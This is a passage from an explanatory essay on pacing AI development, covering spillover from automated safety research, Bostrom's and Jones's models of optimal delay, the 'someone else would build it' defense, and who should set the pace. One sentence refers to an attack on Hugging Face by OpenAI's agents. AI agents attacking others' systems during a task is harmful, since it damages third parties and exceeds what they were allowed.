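General-purpose training makes it difficult for a developer to hold back coding while advancing everything else. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) observes that current methods tend to produce systems with both beneficial and harmful capabilities. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites research showing that reinforcement learning on mathematics also improves models in other fields. A company that trained its models heavily on mathematics and avoided code would therefore probably still see some improvement in coding.

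But the improvement is uneven, and rarer tasks need their own training data. So developers have some control over what a model is good at, but they can add a rare skill more easily than they can leave out a common one. This favors Forethought's strategy of speeding up neglected tools over trying to suppress coding.

A company that held back its models' coding ability would also lose customers to its rivals and slow down its own engineers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists five AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose safety policies cover the risk from AI that improves AI. Yet OpenAI also made an automated research intern one of its goals. A company can more realistically control who uses a coding model first, for example by letting only its safety team use the model during a waiting period, though capability researchers might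 relabel their work as safety work to get access.

### When safety work raises capability

Even honest safety work can speed up AI development, because an AI that does alignment research has to design experiments, write training code and interpret the results, and capability research needs the same skills. Carlsmith lists this among his concerns, but he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI help for safety now, because capability researchers will use AI anyway and safety research would fall further behind.

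The 2029 example shows how much such spillover matters. Developers bring the safety abilities forward by eight months, to November 2028. If each month gained for safety also brings automated AI research forward by some fraction of a month, the results are:

| Months AI research gains for each month safety gains | AI research automated | Safety abilities arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | January 2029 | 2 months before |
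| 0.25 | November 2028 | At the same time |
| 0.5 | September 2028 | 2 months after |
| 1 | May 2028 | 6 months after |

With a fraction of 0.5, the extra work shortens the dangerous gap from six months to two, but the gap begins four months earlier. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people would have done with those four months. With a fraction of 1, the gap stays at six months and everything happens eight months sooner.

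Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that some tools will speed up AI in general, and say that this speedup has to be weighed against the benefit of having the tool early. They expect negotiation tools to speed it up very little, since these have little to do with building AI, and tools that automate research to speed it up more. Automated alignment research is therefore one of the hardest abilities to advance without speeding up AI in general, though it is also one of the most valuable to have early.

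The order in which abilities arrive also matters less if companies don't use them for safety. AI that is equally good at safety and capability research will mostly do whichever a company assigns it. According to 80,000 Hours, as of October 2025 no AI company had committed to using a particular fraction of its AI labor for safety once AI could do the research.

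## Is it right to speed up or delay AI on these grounds?

About 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent most of these deaths, delaying it would lead to more deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

About 62 million people would die during a one-year delay. The delay would cause only some of these deaths, because AI would not prevent every death as soon as it arrived. Bostrom points out that new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach patients around the world. A one percent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. A one-year delay that lowered this risk by one percentage point would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused, even if only people alive today count.

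### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means considering only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like playing Russian roulette.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

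(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97 percent.

That figure compares launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, people can also launch later, and a much smaller risk is enough to justify waiting. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. The best delay is

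t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.1 months when the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 percent. If waiting doesn't make AI safer, launching at once is best, even at a risk of 95 percent.

These delays are probably too short. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than he assumes. With today's death rate, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of 8.1 months. The right delay is somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but it is still years long.

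Bostrom also considers how people value a longer life. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This caution favors waiting longer to launch superintelligence, though a better quality of life afterward would be a reason to launch sooner.

People's interests also conflict. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier date. Bostrom rejects the idea that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, which would favor a later date. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

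In the LessWrong discussion of the Bostrom paper, Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to do well and the world not to end. Another critic said that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct by itself, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

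### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the opposite extreme, in which every possible future life counts. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. By this estimate, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

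Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, despite this apparently overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of their resources, while extinction would waste all of them. He calculated that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For people now alive, the same reduction would be worth a delay of only about five months, at the death rate in his 2026 paper.

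The two papers can be combined to show how the best delay depends on the weight given to future people. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. A year's delay costs the lives of 2.5 percent of people now alive, as in the 2026 paper, but only about a billionth of the value of the long-run future, as in the 2003 paper. The best delay is then:

| Total value of a good future for people not yet born, compared with its value to people now alive | Best delay | Risk at launch |
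| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.1 months | 19 percent |
| One tenth as much | 1.4 years | 17 percent |
| The same | 7.1 years | 9.5 percent |
| Ten times as much | 28 years | 1.1 percent |
| Only future people count | 160 years | About 1 in 100 million |

Anyone who accepts the 2003 estimates should choose a row near the bottom of this table. The supercluster could hold more than ten trillion times as many people as are alive today. Even if each counted a trillionth as much as a living person, together they would count more than ten times as much as everyone now alive. Someone who doubts that people will ever settle other stars could reasonably choose a row nearer the middle.

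Even someone who cares only about the future wouldn't wait millions of years in this example, because after 160 years there is almost no risk left to remove. And if waiting didn't make AI safer, future people would gain nothing from the delay.

These views also change the case for speeding up AI. In the earlier example based on Christiano's half-year, faster early progress lengthened takeoff but ended it six months sooner. On a person-affecting view, ending sooner is partly a gain, because cures could also come six months sooner. For someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, that gain is negligible, and faster progress is worthwhile only if the longer takeoff makes extinction less likely.

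### Weighing growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster economic growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's average consumption. The growth is worth the risk until that multiple reaches ten (10 percent divided by 1 percent).

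People reach that point as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon they reach it depends on how fast the appeal of extra consumption fades. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is equally welcome, a year of life is worth

6 + ln(c)

times a year's consumption. This reaches ten when people are 55 times as rich as today. Getting there takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

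Economists often assume that the appeal fades faster. With a risk-aversion setting of 2, a year of life is worth

7c − 1

times a year's consumption. This reaches ten when people are only 57 percent richer, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, people shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption. Jones says both annual figures are "completely made up".

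In a second version, the whole risk comes at once when people start using AI, and AI may also halve the death rate. The highest acceptable risk is then:

| How fast the appeal of extra consumption fades | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowly (close to logarithmic) | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
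| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9 percent | 27 percent |

Medicine therefore matters much more than money in the two lower rows. Extra consumption adds little once a person has enough, but extra years of life are a direct gain to weigh against the risk of death.

Jones also finds that giving the future much more weight raises the acceptable risk to over 90 percent if AI halves the death rate, since later generations would live longer too. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, and never using it would deprive every later generation of longer lives. If people can instead wait for a safer system, later generations lose almost nothing. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered.

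In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Houlden extended the model to pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

### "Someone else would build it anyway"

Developers often defend dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't. Amodei writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Bostrom warns that a pause could move the work to less scrupulous developers.

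An example with invented numbers shows when this defense succeeds. Suppose a careful developer's AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a rival's carries 20 percent. Let q be the chance that the rival would build its AI if the careful developer didn't. Leaving aside AI's benefits, the careful developer lowers the total risk by building only if

10 percent < q × 20 percent,

so q has to be more than one half. If competition leads the developer to cut corners, and its own risk rises to 15 percent, q has to be more than three quarters. The calculation also assumes that the careful developer's AI replaces the rival's. If both get built and the risks are independent, the total is 28 percent, which is worse than leaving the rival to build alone.

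The defense also depends on when the rival would act. Chinese developers learn so much from American models that the leader's own work is part of what enables the rival to build a given system. Without that work, China might still build the system eventually, but not this year.

If one company stopped, another American company would probably take its place before an authoritarian power could. Amodei's point about authoritarian powers is therefore a reason for some company in a democracy to stay near the frontier, but not for any particular company to do so. It also doesn't justify going as fast as possible, and Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless".

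Several companies can also use this defense at once. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each continue because the other two would, each may be right about the others, even though all three could stop together. A company that relies on this defense should therefore try to reach an agreement that would make it unnecessary, and be willing to stop if its rivals do.

Even when the defense succeeds, the developer is still responsible for its safeguards and any harm its systems do. OpenAI could not have excused the attack on Hugging Face by showing that another company's agents would have done the same a few months later.

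### Arguments that suit the person making them

The overhang argument gave OpenAI a safety reason to build AI soon, which it already had commercial reasons to do. Some critics say that anyone who uses the argument should first prove that it applies. A pause directly delays dangerous AI, and the faster progress afterwards is a side effect that may be smaller. In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause still delays the end of takeoff by about five months. The side effect would outweigh the benefits only if chips or methods accumulated for long enough to matter while safety researchers learned too little to make up for it.

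That is a fair demand of someone who opposes a specific pause. But people who propose one should also have to say what it would limit and how it would end, because those details largely determine whether an overhang builds up.

The overhang argument could be true even if it is convenient for OpenAI. Christiano accepted much of it even though he disapproved of OpenAI's overall effect on safety. People can check whether chips are accumulating without knowing OpenAI's motives. Motives matter more when a company asks the public to trust a judgment that outsiders can't check.

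A useful test is whether someone still follows an argument when doing so goes against their interests. Altman did badly on this test with his 2024 chip plan. OpenAI did better with its training pauses in 2026, though they lasted only weeks.

People can also be biased without being dishonest. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An executive who hopes to benefit personally from AI may therefore sincerely prefer a faster pace than would be best for humanity.

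In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that intelligence does not protect people from this kind of motivated reasoning. He thinks glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, and he worried that Bostrom's 2026 paper would encourage Amodei to hurry. Häggström was responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ends with "We have no time to lose." Amodei has since called for a slowdown, which is some evidence against Häggström's prediction.

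But a slowdown can also serve companies' commercial interests, especially those of the company in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic". When he made them, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wanted the government to require other companies to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already had. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

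Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, replies that a company's need to make money doesn't prove that its leader cares only about money. Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, so Musk and Hassabis had less to gain from keeping the companies in their current positions.

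The suspicion still matters when judging the details of a proposal. A limit that applied equally to every company and that outsiders could verify would be worth considering, whoever proposed it. A rule that lets the leader keep its advantage or judge its own compliance deserves much more doubt. Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day waiting period do burden the company, but probably not much.

### Who should set the pace?

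Karpf mainly objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves, however good their leaders' intentions. Amodei compares outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines.

He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the employees they work beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. He thinks the result would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

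METR's work at Anthropic gives a mixed answer, since METR publicly disagreed with the company but could not publish much of its evidence.

Häggström thinks the public should decide. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would turn down a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, though he cites no survey. A vote would not remove the conflict Bostrom describes, because a young and healthy majority could choose a delay that many older or sicker people would not survive. But that majority has not agreed to the current pace of AI development either.

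Research on public attitudes doesn't clearly support any of the moral views above. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked in the most straightforward way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This suggests most people don't give future generations the enormous weight that *Astronomical Waste* does. Yet governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, so they don't ignore future people. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on the current population.

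Companies that try to set the pace of AI development together face legal risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

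To win, the subscribers would need to show an agreement, and several executives praising the same proposal is weak evidence of one. But antitrust law exists partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be serving themselves at their customers' expense. Customers cannot easily tell a slowdown for safety from one that protects profits.

Amodei had already acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

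A government that set the pace by law would have a better claim to speak for the public, and companies would not need a private agreement to follow that pace. But Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control, and that a temporary pause could become permanent. If few of the people in charge are old or very ill, they may keep extending it. A fixed end date would make this less likely, but it could also release any overhang all at once.
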